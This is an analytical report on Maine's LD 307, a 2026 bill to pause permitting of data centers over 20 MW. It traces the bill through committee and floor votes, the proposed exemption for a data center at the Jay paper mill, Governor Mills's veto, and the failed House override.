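LD 307, like the tax law LD 713, began as a placeholder. Maine's rules allow such a "concept draft", which reserves a bill number for a proposal the sponsor will write later. The House received the bill on January 30, 2025, under the title "An Act Regarding Energy, Utilities and Technology". Its only content was a sentence proposing to update certain laws on those subjects, according to *ME LD307* on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. The draft still did not mention data centers when lawmakers carried it over into 2026.

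The Legislature had already enacted one narrow law on the subject in 2025. LD 912, an emergency measure, limited how much electricity data centers could receive at a certain commercial or industrial site. Most (2026) reminded the energy committee of this law on behalf of the Public Advocate in *Testimony in Support LD 307*.

### The task force and the public hearing

The idea for a statewide plan came from the AI task force that Mills had created in 2024. Its October 2025 report recommended a playbook for responding to data center proposals. Sachs opened her statement in the Maine House Democrats' *Sachs issues statement on governor's decision to veto bill* with that recommendation. But the task force had not studied energy in depth. According to Colan, whose department took part, it left power supply, grid connections, ratepayer protection and data center locations, among other issues, for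 further study. Because the task force recommended a playbook rather than a pause, its advice supported LD 307's study council more directly than the moratorium.

The bill had no content until January 30, 2026, exactly a year after its introduction, when a draft circulated that would have created only an Artificial Intelligence Data Center Coordination Council. The committee held its public hearing on that draft on February 5. Sachs told her colleagues that the council was "not about accelerating or discouraging development".

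The state's energy department, the Public Advocate and Central Maine Power all supported the draft. Bowman (2026), speaking for the utility in *Testimony in Support of LD 307*, said Maine should plan before projects "are fully proposed or permitted". The utility expected to hold a seat on the council and to advise it on what upgrades data centers would need and how to avoid raising costs for existing customers.

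In *Testimony in Support of LD 307*, Shapiro (2026) argued on behalf of the Natural Resources Council of Maine that technology companies elsewhere were paying far above market prices for energy, so Maine had no reason to lower its standards to attract them. Shapiro suggested that, because nobody was then proposing a large AI data center in Maine, the committee should consider a moratorium on projects above a certain size until the state had protections in place.

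### A pause added after the hearing

A week later, on February 12, Sachs proposed a moratorium at a work session, a meeting where a committee discusses and rewrites a bill. The public can watch but normally speaks only if invited by the committee. Route Fifty reported that the new draft covered both the construction and the permitting of data centers above 20 MW.

Critics objected to this order of events, and the governor noted in the veto letter that the moratorium came "after the public hearing". People at the hearing could not comment on a pause that was not yet in the bill, and Central Maine Power and the state agencies had supported only a council. The developers with the most to lose, those in Jay and Sanford, had even less opportunity to comment. The Sun Journal reported that their proposals emerged in the weeks after lawmakers began considering the ban.

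A second objection was that the state would be restricting an industry before studying it. *Weekly Advocacy Update February 23rd, 2026* (2026), a newsletter on pending bills, warned that a moratorium would tell businesses that Maine did not welcome data centers before the state fully understood their effects. It also called for more business representatives on the council.

The complaint about procedure was fair, but it can be overstated. Shapiro had raised the idea of a moratorium at the hearing. The committee then held four work sessions between February 12 and March 5, and opponents had two months to lobby before the final vote. Still, a second hearing would have required little of the committee and would have let the Jay and Sanford developers make their case in public before the committee voted.

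The objection about studying first is harder to settle. A pause keeps developers from getting permits during the study, but it may also delay projects that the study would have found harmless. Such a delay could have mattered a great deal to a town like Jay.

### The committee vote

The energy committee voted 8 to 5 for the bill on March 5, the Sun Journal reported. By then the committee had moved the end of the pause from July 2028 to 90 days after the 2027 legislative session adjourned, a date Sachs expected to fall around October, according to the Portland Press Herald's *No more Maine data centers for now, lawmakers say* (2026). Any new data center rules passed as ordinary laws in that session would have taken effect at the same time. The written version, filed on March 20, set a fixed end date of November 1, 2027.

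A Maine committee that disagrees can send the full Legislature several competing reports. The energy committee sent three, listed in the Maine House of Representatives' *The Advance Journal and Calendar of the House of Representatives* (2026):

- Report A, with eight supporters, contained the pause and the council that the Legislature later passed.
- Report B, with three supporters, contained a similar pause but let the PUC grant exemption orders.
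- Report C, with two supporters, recommended rejecting the bill.

Despite the 8–5 vote, 11 of the committee's 13 members backed some version of a moratorium, and most of the disagreement was about exceptions. Report B was stricter than Report A in one respect. It would have stopped state agencies from approving grants, loans and other discretionary incentives for large data centers during the pause, according to the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*.

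### The floor debates

The House took up the bill on March 26. It refused to cut off debate, 68 to 55, then accepted Report A, 80 to 62. Representative Steven Foster, a Republican from Dexter, argued that month that existing environmental and local rules already covered data centers. He also said that opponents of data centers had stoked fear, and that Maine would not see facilities as large as those in other states. Sachs presented the pause as compatible with innovation. She said that Maine had always embraced new industries but also understood the stewardship of its land, water and communities.

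The bill then waited in the House for 11 days. The House calendar for April 3 still listed it as unfinished business, although Bloomberg Government's *Maine Weighs First-in-Nation Pause on Data Center Construction* (2026) had reported on April 2 that the Senate was reviewing it. The article also reported that Mills had signaled support, with some changes. On April 6 the House rejected an exemption amendment, 115 to 29, and approved the text of the bill, 82 to 62.

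The Senate debated the bill on April 8. Senator Mark Lawrence, a Democrat from York County who led the energy committee with Sachs, said the state needed time to "absorb and understand" the effects of data centers. Senator Jeff Timberlake, a Republican from Androscoggin County, would not support a bill that held back business in a community that was "dying for commerce". According to Budion, Democrats answered the economic argument by pointing to household costs. Lawrence said that gas and oil prices were already driving up electricity prices and that Maine did not need another risk.

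Senator Matt Harrington, a York County Republican, argued that developers would build the projects whether or not Maine allowed them. They would go to states that got 70 percent of their power from coal, he said, and "we will be the tailpipe for that." Coal plants do emit roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per MWh as the gas plants that usually meet extra demand in New England. But few states rely on coal that heavily, and delaying a few Maine projects by about 15 months would have moved very little demand to those states.

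Harrington's point also weakened Lawrence's argument about costs, because a project that moved to Massachusetts would still draw power from the regional market that supplies most of Maine.

Senator Grohoski had a different answer to the claim that Maine would lose investment. She said people were already blocking projects in their towns because they did not trust the state to protect them, and that if Maine did not work out how to regulate data centers, "they're not going to happen anyhow." Lewiston's rejection of the 24 MW project supports her argument, but the argument doesn't apply to Jay, where the town government wanted the data center.

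Foster and Sachs debated jobs again in the House on April 14, the day of the final votes. "This is all about jobs for me," Foster said. Sachs replied that in other parts of the country "promises of employment were not realized", and called the bill a "thoughtful, pragmatic pause". National research on data center jobs supports Sachs on permanent jobs but gives Foster a reasonable case on construction jobs. Jason Shedlock of the Maine Building Trades had made the same case in the debate over LD 713.

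Foster argued that nobody would build a giant data center in Maine and that the ban would reduce employment. These arguments are consistent if he meant that mid-sized projects would provide the jobs. The 82 MW Jay proposal, for example, was much smaller than the biggest hyperscale campuses but four times the bill's threshold.

### Lobbying on both sides

Business groups objected more forcefully once the bill included a pause. Patrick Woodcock, head of the Maine State Chamber of Commerce, told reporters he was "100% against" a blanket ban with no exceptions for existing proposals. In a letter urging Mills to veto the bill, he wrote that it "would make Maine an outlier" and hurt its ability to compete, according to Bloomberg Government. He accepted the need for planning, so he opposed the pause more than the council. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said Maine would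 lose investment, high-wage jobs and tax revenue to neighboring states.

Woodcock also argued that the "balance sheet of these new data centers" was the way to finance advanced nuclear reactors, which the six New England states had agreed on March 31 to explore, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). A pause until late 2027 would have made little difference to any long-run funding from data center companies, because a reactor takes many years to plan and build.

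Tony Buxton, a lawyer whose firm represented the Sanford proposal, said data centers could fill the "holes" that closed mills had left in the grid. Montana Towers of the Maine Policy Institute, a free-market group, told the Associated Press that many of the concerns were "luddite in nature."

The bill's supporters stressed public opinion. By April 14, 4,900 people had sent letters to lawmakers and the governor through an online petition run by Our Power, a nonprofit that campaigns on energy. Seth Berry, who runs the group and is a former House chair of the energy committee, called the response "unprecedented" and said Maine people "overwhelmingly" supported the bill.

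The letters show that the campaign was well organized, but they don't show what most residents thought. A national Quinnipiac University poll in March found that 65 percent of adults opposed an AI data center in their own community and 24 percent supported one. Among opponents, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a main reason and 64 percent gave water use. The poll is better evidence of public concern, although someone who doesn't want a data center nearby may still think another town should be free to accept one.

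### The wait for funding

On April 8, after the Senate had accepted Report A, the House voted 83 to 66 to enact the bill. Enactment is each chamber's final vote before a bill goes to the governor. The Senate had not yet held its enactment vote when Budion reported the next evening that lawmakers had given the moratorium final approval. Because the bill would spend $95,000 from the General Fund, the Senate had placed it on the "special appropriations table", where lawmakers choose which unbudgeted bills to fund with the money left over.

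The Legislature's budget committee moved about 60 of the 253 bills on the table forward that weekend, including LD 307 (Davis 2026, *Budget committee funds data center ban, dozens of other measures*). The vote on LD 307 split along party lines. Representative Jack Ducharme of Madison, the lead Republican on the budget, said Maine was "putting up a closed sign on the big green bridge in Kittery", where the main highway enters the state from New Hampshire.

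The committee's decision to pay for the council from a PUC account changed the bill's text, so both chambers had to approve it again. They sent it back and forth on April 13 until they agreed on the new wording, then enacted it on April 14, one day before the Legislature was due to adjourn. If the budget committee had left the bill on the table, the moratorium would probably have died for lack of $95,000 in funding.

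### How the parties voted

| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | Energy committee | Recommend the bill with a pause | 8 | 5 |
| March 26 | House | Accept Report A | 80 | 62 |
| April 6 | House | Approve the text | 82 | 62 |
| April 8 | Senate | Accept Report A | 21 | 14 |
| April 8 | House | First enactment vote | 83 | 66 |
| April 14 | House | Final enactment vote | 79 | 62 |
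| April 14 | Senate | Final enactment vote | 21 | 13 |

Governing reported that most Democrats supported the bill and most Republicans opposed it, with some bipartisan support in the House. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 736* (2026), the record of the April 6 vote, lists members by name but not by party. Tiffany Strout and William Tuell, whom the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk lists as Republicans, voted yes. Tiffany Roberts, a Democrat according to PolicyRisk's *Maine LD 2173* (2026), voted no.

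After the final vote, Sachs thanked lawmakers for "strong, bipartisan support" in a statement from the Maine House Democrats. The support was bipartisan in the House, but "strong" overstates it, since most Republicans voted no.

The Maine State Senate's *Roll Call #906* (2026) shows 21 votes in favor on April 8, and the Maine State Senate's *Roll Call #955* (2026) shows the same number on April 14, when the opposition had one fewer vote because Timberlake was excused. In the House, yes votes fell from 83 to 79 between the two enactment votes, while the number of absent members rose from one to nine.

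Supporters won all of these votes but never reached two-thirds, getting 56 to 57 percent in the House and at most 62 percent in the Senate. An emergency clause, which would have started the pause as soon as the governor signed the bill, needed two-thirds of all elected members, or about 100 votes in the 151-seat House. Overriding a veto by Mills would take two-thirds of those voting, so supporters would need some opponents to switch sides or be absent.

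## The Jay mill project and the rejected exemption

Mills would have signed LD 307 if it had exempted a data center planned for the closed Androscoggin Mill in the Franklin County town of Jay. Lawmakers did not choose Amendment B, the committee's competing version, which would have let developers ask the PUC for an exemption order. On April 6, the House also refused to add an exemption on the floor that could have let the project go ahead.

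### The mill and the plans that failed

International Paper opened the mill in 1965, and it once employed more than a thousand people, according to the Bangor Daily News (2026). An explosion crippled it in 2020. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Maine Governor's Office) attributes the explosion to a boiler, while *Androscoggin Mill in Jay Maine Undergoes Transformation* (The Boulos Company, 2024) attributes it to a pulp digester, the vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp. The second account fits better because the owner, Pixelle Specialty Solutions, then brought in pulp from elsewhere for a while. Pixelle stopped making paper there in March 2023.

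At the time, the mill made up an estimated 22 percent of Jay's tax base. If the town had lost all of that value, it would have had to raise its tax rate by about 28 percent to collect the same amount.

Tony McDonald, a senior partner at the real estate firm Boulos, formed JGT2 Redevelopment in December 2023 with New Mill Capital, which buys and resells industrial property. JGT2 bought the mill, with about 1,000 acres of land and 1.4 million square feet of buildings. In March 2024 Mills went to Jay to announce the first big tenant, Godfrey Forest Products, which planned to make wood panels there and employ more than 150 people. The plan collapsed, and The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board approves town meeting warrant, backs data center plan* reports that McDonald said federal tariffs had undermined Godfrey's financing.

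In the veto letter, Mills wrote that the town had worked for two years on the data center. The two years probably cover the effort to redevelop the mill as a whole. On March 13, 2026, the Bangor Daily News described the data center plan as previously unreported. Ten days later, McDonald apologized to the select board for not keeping it informed as plans changed, according to the Town of Jay's *Selectboard Minutes* (2026).

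### The data center proposal

JGT2 had an agreement for Sentinel Data Centers, a New York company, to occupy 1 million square feet on two floors of the mill. The facility would have been a colocation center. JGT2 had to strip out the old equipment and hand over the building by the end of 2026. Sentinel would then develop the site during 2027 and open in early 2028, according to McDonald in The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*.

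McDonald told the select board that the $550 million price was "just in real estate". The computers would typically be worth another 1.5 to 2 times the construction cost, or $825 million to $1.1 billion if all $550 million went into construction. Shiloh LaFreniere, the town manager, estimated that a $550 million valuation would bring Jay more than $6 million a year in property tax, before any tax on equipment.

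McDonald also described the project as "a small language model", unlike the giant AI centers people feared. A small language model is an AI program, not a building, so the town learned little from this description about what the center would do.

Reports of the March 23 meeting give very different figures for the project's power use. The Sun Journal put its initial demand at about 82 MW. The Maine Monitor reported that solar panels would supply up to 150 MW and that the center would draw at most 25 MW from Central Maine Power on cloudy days, well within the utility's 82 MW supply at the site.

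The 25 MW figure is hard to reconcile with an 82 MW load, because on a dark day the site would have to supply the other 57 MW itself. Four nearby hydroelectric stations can produce about 25 MW when the river is high enough, which leaves 32 MW for the mill's gas turbines or for batteries. The solar supply was doubtful too. In 2024 Boulos wrote that the site could support a 75 MW solar farm, half of what McDonald promised. Another company, Walden Renewables, was planning a large solar farm partly on mill land, but the Sun Journal reported that it was still years from completion in February 2026. Residents objected to it in August.

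The 82 MW figure is therefore safer for judging the project's effect on the grid. If the center drew that much all year, it would use about 718,000 MWh, equal to 6.3 percent of Maine's 2024 electricity sales. Even at 25 MW, the project would have exceeded LD 307's threshold.

The data center would take about 300,000 gallons of water a day from the Androscoggin River to replace what it loses to evaporation. McDonald called the system closed-loop, but if it loses that much water, it releases at least some of its heat by evaporation. His comparison with the mill was correct, though. The mill used 35 to 45 million gallons a day, so the data center would use less than 1 percent as much. Even if 300,000 gallons is an average and use on the hottest day is six times higher, that day's use would be about 5 percent of the mill's.

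McDonald said in March that the site already had the permits it needed. JGT2 had applied to take over the mill's state licenses for site development, wastewater, air emissions and solid waste, according to an order by the Maine Department of Environmental Protection. The PUC had approved its use of the hydroelectric power. McDonald also said the project needed no zoning change or approval from Jay's planning board, because it would reuse an industrial building. This weakens the argument that LD 307 would have overruled the town, because although Jay's government supported the project, the pause was most likely to affect state approvals.

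**Jobs.** The published estimates differ slightly:

| Source | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Bangor Daily News, March 13 | 800 to 1,000 | At least 125 |
| Town of Jay minutes, March 23 | 800 to 1,000 | 125 to 150 |
| Veto letter from the Office of the Governor of Maine, April 24 | More than 800 | At least 100 |

The March figures came from McDonald, and Mills's seem to be more cautious versions of them. McDonald also said that more than 80 percent of the workers would come from western Maine. Sachs said she never saw evidence for the promised jobs and other benefits, which seemed "overstated at best", according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026). National research suggests that such forecasts should be treated cautiously, especially for colocation centers. But even 100 permanent jobs would matter in a town of Jay's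 size, though they would replace only a small part of what the mill once provided.

### How an exemption order would have worked

Amendment B would have let any developer petition the PUC for an exemption, and did not name Jay. The PUC would have held an adjudicatory proceeding, a formal case decided on evidence. The developer would have had to pass nine tests, five about its preparations and four about the data center's effects. The PUC could have consulted other agencies and local water systems, and attached conditions to protect ratepayers, water resources, gas customers or grid reliability.

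Passing every test would not have guaranteed an exemption, because the text let the PUC decide "in its discretion". An exemption order would only have let towns and agencies consider the project as if the pause did not exist, and the project would still have needed all its permits.

The next table applies each test in the Maine Legislature's text to what was publicly known about Jay before the veto.

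| Test | Public facts about Jay | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the site before the law took effect | JGT2 had owned it since December 2023 | Pass |
| By the same date, a binding grid agreement, or the utility's written confirmation of capacity that needs no upgrades paid for through rates | McDonald said Central Maine Power had assured him of 82 MW | Pass if the assurance was in writing |
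| Ability to sign a binding construction or redevelopment contract in time | JGT2 had a contract to deliver the building to Sentinel | Probably pass |
| Ability to make a substantial financial commitment in time | JGT2 and Sentinel had published no financing details | Unknown |
| An arrangement with the utility that makes the project pay for all upgrades it needs | McDonald said it needed none | Unknown |
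| No material increase in transmission and distribution costs | The project would reuse a substation with spare capacity | Probably pass |
| Demand no higher than the level the utility documented | McDonald's figures ranged from 25 to 82 MW, with room to grow | Depends on the figure in the petition |
| No material harm to water supplies or wastewater treatment | It would use under 1 percent of the mill's water | Probably pass |
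| No material increase in other gas customers' costs | The mill had its own gas line, but its future gas use was unclear | Unknown |

Jay fits these tests so well that the committee may have had it in mind. The tests favor a developer that already owns a site with a strong grid connection, which is usually an old industrial property. McDonald said that few other Maine mills would suit a data center, because most have very old buildings and rely on hydroelectric power that is not dependable enough.

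The financial tests would have been the hardest for Jay. The PUC would have needed evidence of the ability to make a commitment, though not a signed loan. Sentinel had developed about 1.6 million square feet since 2001, according to *Sentinel*, from the industry database Baxtel. At 1 million square feet, Jay would have been a very large project for the company.

The demand test would have required McDonald to commit to a single demand figure. McDonald later said the supply at Jay could grow from 82 MW to 200 or 220 MW without grid changes, but Amendment B's 100 MW limit on increases would have prevented most of that growth during the pause.

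If the PUC had granted the exemption, it would have had to pass any resulting savings on grid costs to ratepayers by the next general rate case or stranded-cost case. That would have tested McDonald's claim that the data center could slightly lower rates.

None of the nine tests covered the wholesale price of electricity. The PUC could perhaps have addressed it through a condition, such as requiring Sentinel to pay for new generation, but it had no duty to. This is a serious gap, because a project that raised the average wholesale price by just 53 cents per MWh would cost Maine customers about $6 million more a year, as much as the minimum property tax LaFreniere expected for Jay.

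Developers also could not have petitioned until the law took effect in July 2026, the month McDonald planned to begin demolition. The amendment set no deadline for a decision, so even a successful petition would have left Jay's customers waiting, perhaps for months, to learn whether the project could get the rest of its permits.

### The votes on an exemption

The House set Amendment B aside on March 26 when it accepted Report A, the version without exemptions. But Mills still wanted Jay exempted, and McDonald told the select board that he expected someone to offer an amendment on the floor. "I don't want to kill 307," he said. "That bill just isn't about us."

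The House voted on such an amendment, H-969, on April 6. It would have kept Report A's pause but allowed some projects to go ahead if the PUC found that they were viable and would have minimal effect on the grid, according to Citizen Portal's *House narrows data-center moratorium, rejects narrow carve-out for Jay project* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate. Most of the discussion was about Jay, but Sanford or another project could have tried to qualify on the same terms.

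The Maine House of Representatives rejected the amendment 29 to 115 (*Roll Call No. 735*, 2026). Sachs had made the motion on H-969, according to PolicyRisk's *LD 307*, but she voted against it. This suggests she made the motion so that the House would settle the question, not because she favored an exemption.

The exemption lost by such a wide margin that some of the bill's opponents must have voted against it too. The House approved the text of the bill the same day, 82 to 62. If the same 144 members took part in both votes, at least 33 of the 62 who opposed the moratorium also opposed exempting projects from it. Some may have disliked special treatment for one town. According to the summary, one member put it as "all or nothing." Opponents also had a tactical reason to reject the exemption, because the governor was more likely to sign a bill that exempted Jay.

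The Piscataquis Observer reported that Representative Tracy Quint, a Republican from Hodgdon, later blamed both parties for rejecting an amendment. Her criticism seems fair if the aim was both to pass a moratorium and to save the Jay project, but voting no made more sense for members who wanted only one of those.

The Senate accepted the version without exemptions on April 8. LegiScan's *Bill Amendment* also lists a Senate amendment to that version, S-665, which was probably about funding. Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for Senate Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* describes a proposal by Senator Rotundo of Androscoggin County to move the council's $95,000 out of the General Fund, as H-1051 did in the House. The final bill had no exemption for any project.

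### Was an exemption fair?

The first argument for exempting Jay was the work JGT2 had already done. The company had bought the mill before lawmakers proposed a pause. By March it had removed asbestos, demolished about 425,000 square feet of unusable buildings and begun shipping the paper machines to Pakistan. McDonald said the project could not wait two years. If the data center had still lacked a permit when the pause ended, it could not have opened in early 2028 as planned.

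But much of the earlier work would have been useful to any industrial tenant. McDonald told Bruns in *SHUTDOWN 2.0* that the original concept for the site did not involve data centers. A pause could have lost JGT2 its tenant and delayed the project by many months, but it would not have wasted everything the company had spent since 2023.

Supporters also pointed to local approval. Jay's select board voted 4 to 0 for a letter of support, with Gary McGrane abstaining because he wanted more information. Three county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce also backed the project. In July, O'Connor (2026) reported in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* that the developer had solicited local letters to give the governor "cover" for a veto. McDonald had asked for the town's letter at a public meeting, and officials may well have meant what they wrote. Still,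 the letters are better evidence of what local leaders thought than of what residents wanted, since Jay held no public vote on the data center.

Opponents of the exemption argued that it would favor one town over other rural communities. An exemption based on general criteria partly addresses this objection, because other developers could use it too. But a developer without an old mill's power connection would have had little chance of qualifying.

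A stronger objection was that Jay would collect the property tax, while customers across Maine and the rest of New England would share any increase in wholesale electricity prices. Neal Gabler, a Topsham resident who supported the moratorium, doubted that even Jay would gain much. News From The States' *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto* reported him as saying that there was money to be made, but not "by the people in Jay."

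On balance, an exemption with tests like those in Amendment B was a reasonable compromise on grid costs and water. It also needed a test for the cost of supply, to protect people outside Jay.

### Jay after the veto

McDonald said after the veto that the project was alive. About seven weeks later, in June, Sentinel told JGT2 that it did not intend to go ahead "at this point." LaFreniere announced that the project was on hold while JGT2 talked to other companies, according to Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). A spokesperson for Mills said the governor was disappointed and would keep supporting redevelopment of the mill.

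McDonald blamed opponents of data centers. He told Bruns that Sentinel had been trying to secure customers for 2028, and that the public fight made those customers worry that someone would delay or stop the project. If so, the moratorium bill helped discourage data center development without becoming law. But his account also shows that the project was still uncertain in April, when Mills described it as under contract, because Sentinel apparently still needed commitments from the customers who would fill the building.

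Its departure also came before LD 307 would have taken effect. Under Amendment B, JGT2 would have entered the PUC process in July without an operator, which would have made the tests on contracts and financing much harder to pass. An exemption in April might have reassured Sentinel's customers, but a pending PUC case could also have worried them.

McDonald said in June that he had two other potential data center offers and interest from large manufacturers. On November 9, JGT2 applied for new permits to revive the data center project, according to *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026). Baxtel listed the filings as applications to the Department of Environmental Protection for an amended site permit and an air emissions license. Either the plan had changed since March or the mill's existing permits had not been enough. LD 307 would have barred the department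 from accepting either application if the new plan was for 20 MW or more.

It was unclear in early December who would run the center. A November headline on Baxtel linked Sentinel to the revived plan, but the same page still listed Sentinel's project as withdrawn. According to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*, JGT2 planned a December 10 open house to answer residents' questions about a data center in part of the mill. By then the project also faced a less friendly governor-elect, Hannah Pingree.

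### Loring and Sanford

The 20 MW threshold would have affected a smaller developer at the former Loring Air Force Base, where LiquidCool Solutions, a Minnesota company, leased a 115,000-square-foot warehouse. The building had 2 MW and Versant Power had promised another 24 MW, so the project would have exceeded the threshold by 6 MW if officials had counted the power available to it. LiquidCool could have stayed below 20 MW by using less than 18 MW of the promised power.

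The County reported in March that Herb Zien, LiquidCool's vice chair, thought the company could work within that limit, but that it had become an issue as LiquidCool tried to complete its financing. A lender might reasonably offer less for a center that could not use all of its power or grow toward the 50 MW Zien had mentioned.

Amendment B might have helped the Jay project. LiquidCool could have used Versant's agreement as evidence for the grid test if it confirmed that ratepayers would not have to fund upgrades. The lease would have counted as site control only if it was binding and long-term. LiquidCool's immersion cooling would have made the water test easy to pass. The financing test was less certain, since Zien said "nothing is 100% until the money is in the bank".

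When LiquidCool announced the project in October 2025, Zien expected it to open in about six months. In March 2026 he hoped to complete the financing within a month and open six months later, around October. The veto removed the threat of a 20 MW limit, but the project still needed financing. LiquidCool does not appear to have announced an opening by early December.

Much less is public about the $300 million Sanford proposal. Residents complained that they had too little information about its possible effects on the environment and community. Tony Buxton, the lawyer whose firm represented the Sanford project, also worked with McDonald on the Jay project. He said in March that nobody would propose new projects until lawmakers settled the bill, because investors want to know they are welcome.

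The veto did not give Sanford's developer that certainty, because the City Council then adopted its own 91-day pause. Construction does not appear to have begun by December. No details of the project's load, grid agreement or financing are public, so it is unclear whether it would have qualified for an exemption order.

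## The governor's veto and the failed override

Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24, ten days after the Legislature enacted it, objecting that it would stop the data center planned for the closed mill in Jay. In her letter to lawmakers, quoted by the Maine Governor's Office, she still called a moratorium "appropriate" because of massive data centers' effects on the environment and electricity rates in other states.

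### The argument for the veto

Mills, a longtime resident of Franklin County, argued that Jay was a special case. The town had lost its mill in 2023, earlier plans for the site had failed, and local governments wanted the data center. The developers would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and power connection. Mills expected this to "avoid the adverse impacts cited in the bill", including higher costs for ratepayers. She had supported an exemption for the project and would have signed the bill with one. She added that the state could still study data centers because she could create a council by executive order.

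She was right that the study did not need LD 307. Her council first met on June 3, eight weeks before the bill could have taken effect. But the bill's supporters also wanted to keep large projects from getting permits while the council worked, and the executive order did not prevent that.

The governor's claim about ratepayers relied on the developers' promises. Tony McDonald, the developer, said the mill's agreement with Central Maine Power would make the data center pay for any grid upgrades (Budion, 2026, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*). That promise did not cover any rise in regional electricity prices.

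The veto let both the Jay project and the Sanford proposal from the Texas company multiFUELS go ahead, although Mills thought a moratorium was appropriate in general. An exemption for Jay alone would have left Sanford under the pause. Anthony Buxton, the company's lawyer, put the Sanford proposal at 100 to 200 MW, Common Dreams reported.

The Legislature had little time left for a compromise. The Maine County Commissioners Association's *Maine Legislative Update* (2026) reported that one more legislative day remained, April 29, and that members were arguing over whether they could take up unfinished bills after the official adjournment date of April 15. Supporters had taken a known risk by sending Mills the bill without an exemption. On the day of the final votes, the Sun Journal reported that she was concerned about Jay and that it was unclear whether she would sign.

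### Replies from supporters of the pause

Sachs called the decision "simply wrong" and accused Mills of "rejecting the advice of her own task force." The accusation is only partly fair, because the task force had recommended a plan rather than a moratorium, and Mills's council could still write that plan.

Sachs also said most Maine people wanted the pause. By the day of the veto, Our Power had helped organize nearly 6,880 letters to officials, about 2,000 more than by April 14. Letters are weak evidence of majority opinion, however.

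In the override debate on April 29, Sachs challenged what Mills had written about Jay. According to News From The States, she made four main points:

- Some of the project's permits were for an earlier plan at the mill, and the state had not issued others.
- The energy committee had asked for proof that the data center would use little water and energy, and had not received it.
- Jay's officials learned of the data center only after Sachs introduced her bill.
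- Mills had not agreed to meet her or provided details to support the promises about the project.

Sachs, whose father had worked at the mill, told the House that the people of Jay deserved "facts, not promises." Sentinel, the project's operator, withdrew in June, and the mill owner applied for new permits in November. Both events support her doubts.

Representative Ambureen Rana, a Democrat from Bangor, objected to exemptions in general because a data center could affect people outside the host town. Her objection was probably the strongest reply to the veto, because a town can't consent on behalf of electricity customers elsewhere.

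Representative Daniel Ankeles, a Democrat from Brunswick, argued that the Jay project might have survived the pause in some form, although McDonald had said it could not wait. Sentinel left even though no pause took effect, so neither claim was tested.

### Replies from opponents of any pause

Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, praised the veto as a sign that Maine was "open for business," although the governor had just endorsed a moratorium. Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican from Winter Harbor, argued in the House that data centers mattered to national security and that the country's enemies would keep building them. But a pause of about 15 months in a state with nine data centers would have had very little effect on the country's computing capacity.

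Representative Steven Foster, a Dexter Republican who had opposed the bill throughout, praised Mills for trying to let the Jay project and perhaps others go ahead. "This is about local control," he said, according to Kail in *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills’ veto of data center ban*.

Seth Berry of Our Power questioned whether opponents of the moratorium really wanted local control. He told Common Dreams that the exemption amendment, which failed 29 to 115, would also have allowed data centers in any community that held a referendum. Berry said the "vast majority" of those who voted against the amendment also opposed any moratorium. But only 62 members voted against the bill's text that day, so they could have made up at most 54 percent of the 115. Still, at least 33 of the 62 probably did vote against the amendment, which partly supports Berry's point.

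### The override rule and the count

Under Article IV of Maine's Constitution, a vetoed bill returns to the chamber where it began. If two-thirds vote to override the veto, the bill goes to the other chamber, where an override also needs two-thirds. LD 307 began in the House, so the House voted first.

Preti Flaherty's *Legislature Finally Adjourns Sine Die* (2026), a law firm's update, describes the threshold as two-thirds of those present. The Maine House of Representatives calculated it from the members who voted:

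72 yes + 65 no = 137 votes

137 × 2/3 = 91.3, which rounds up to 92

92 − 72 = 20 votes short.

Supporters could have closed that gap by persuading 20 opponents to switch sides. If nobody switched, 29 opponents would have had to miss the vote, leaving 72 yes votes out of 108. Even if all 13 absent members had voted yes, the override would have failed 85 to 65, with 100 votes needed.

The bill had never come close to a two-thirds majority in the House. The next table compares each recorded vote from April 6 onward with the override threshold.

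| Date | Question | Yes | No | Absent | Two-thirds of those voting | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Approve the text | 82 | 62 | 6 | 96 | 14 |
| April 8 | First enactment vote | 83 | 66 | 1 | 100 | 17 |
| April 14 | Final enactment vote | 79 | 62 | 9 | 94 | 15 |
| April 29 | Override the veto | 72 | 65 | 13 | 92 | 20 |

The Senate was much closer to an override than the House, which was therefore the main obstacle. The Senate had voted 21–13 to enact the bill, two votes short of the 23 an override would have required with the same attendance.

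### Who changed sides

The bill lost seven yes votes between final enactment and the override attempt, as opponents gained three votes and four more members were absent. The Maine House of Representatives' record of the April 6 vote lists members by name, and comparing it with the override vote shows which members changed their vote or were absent. Some of them may already have done so by April 14, when support had fallen from 82 to 79.

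| April 6 | April 29 | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Bridgeo, Bunker, Dill, Gifford, Lajoie, Rollins, Woodsome |
| Yes | Absent | Kessler, Montell, Pluecker, Skold, Supica |
| No | Yes | Flynn |
| No | Absent | Adams, Ducharme, Fredette, Lanigan, Paul |
| Absent | Yes | Crafts |
| Absent | No | Hymes, Libby |
| Absent | Absent | Crockett, Doudera, Griffin |

Five earlier supporters and five earlier opponents missed the override vote. The seven members who switched from yes to no hurt the bill more than the absences did. But even if all seven had stayed with the bill and the five missing supporters had attended, the result would have been 84 to 58, 11 votes short of an override.

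The roll call does not record why members switched their votes. Some may have found the case for Jay persuasive, and others may have been reluctant to override the governor. The Legislature had never overridden a Mills veto, according to the Maine County Commissioners Association.

The House debated for more than an hour on April 29 and voted down, 65 to 70, a motion to cut off discussion. Catherine Whitaker, a Brunswick resident who came to support the bill, thought lawmakers had made up their minds beforehand. She seems to have been mostly right, since 126 of the 134 members who voted on both April 6 and April 29 took the same side each time.

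### Two errors in news reports

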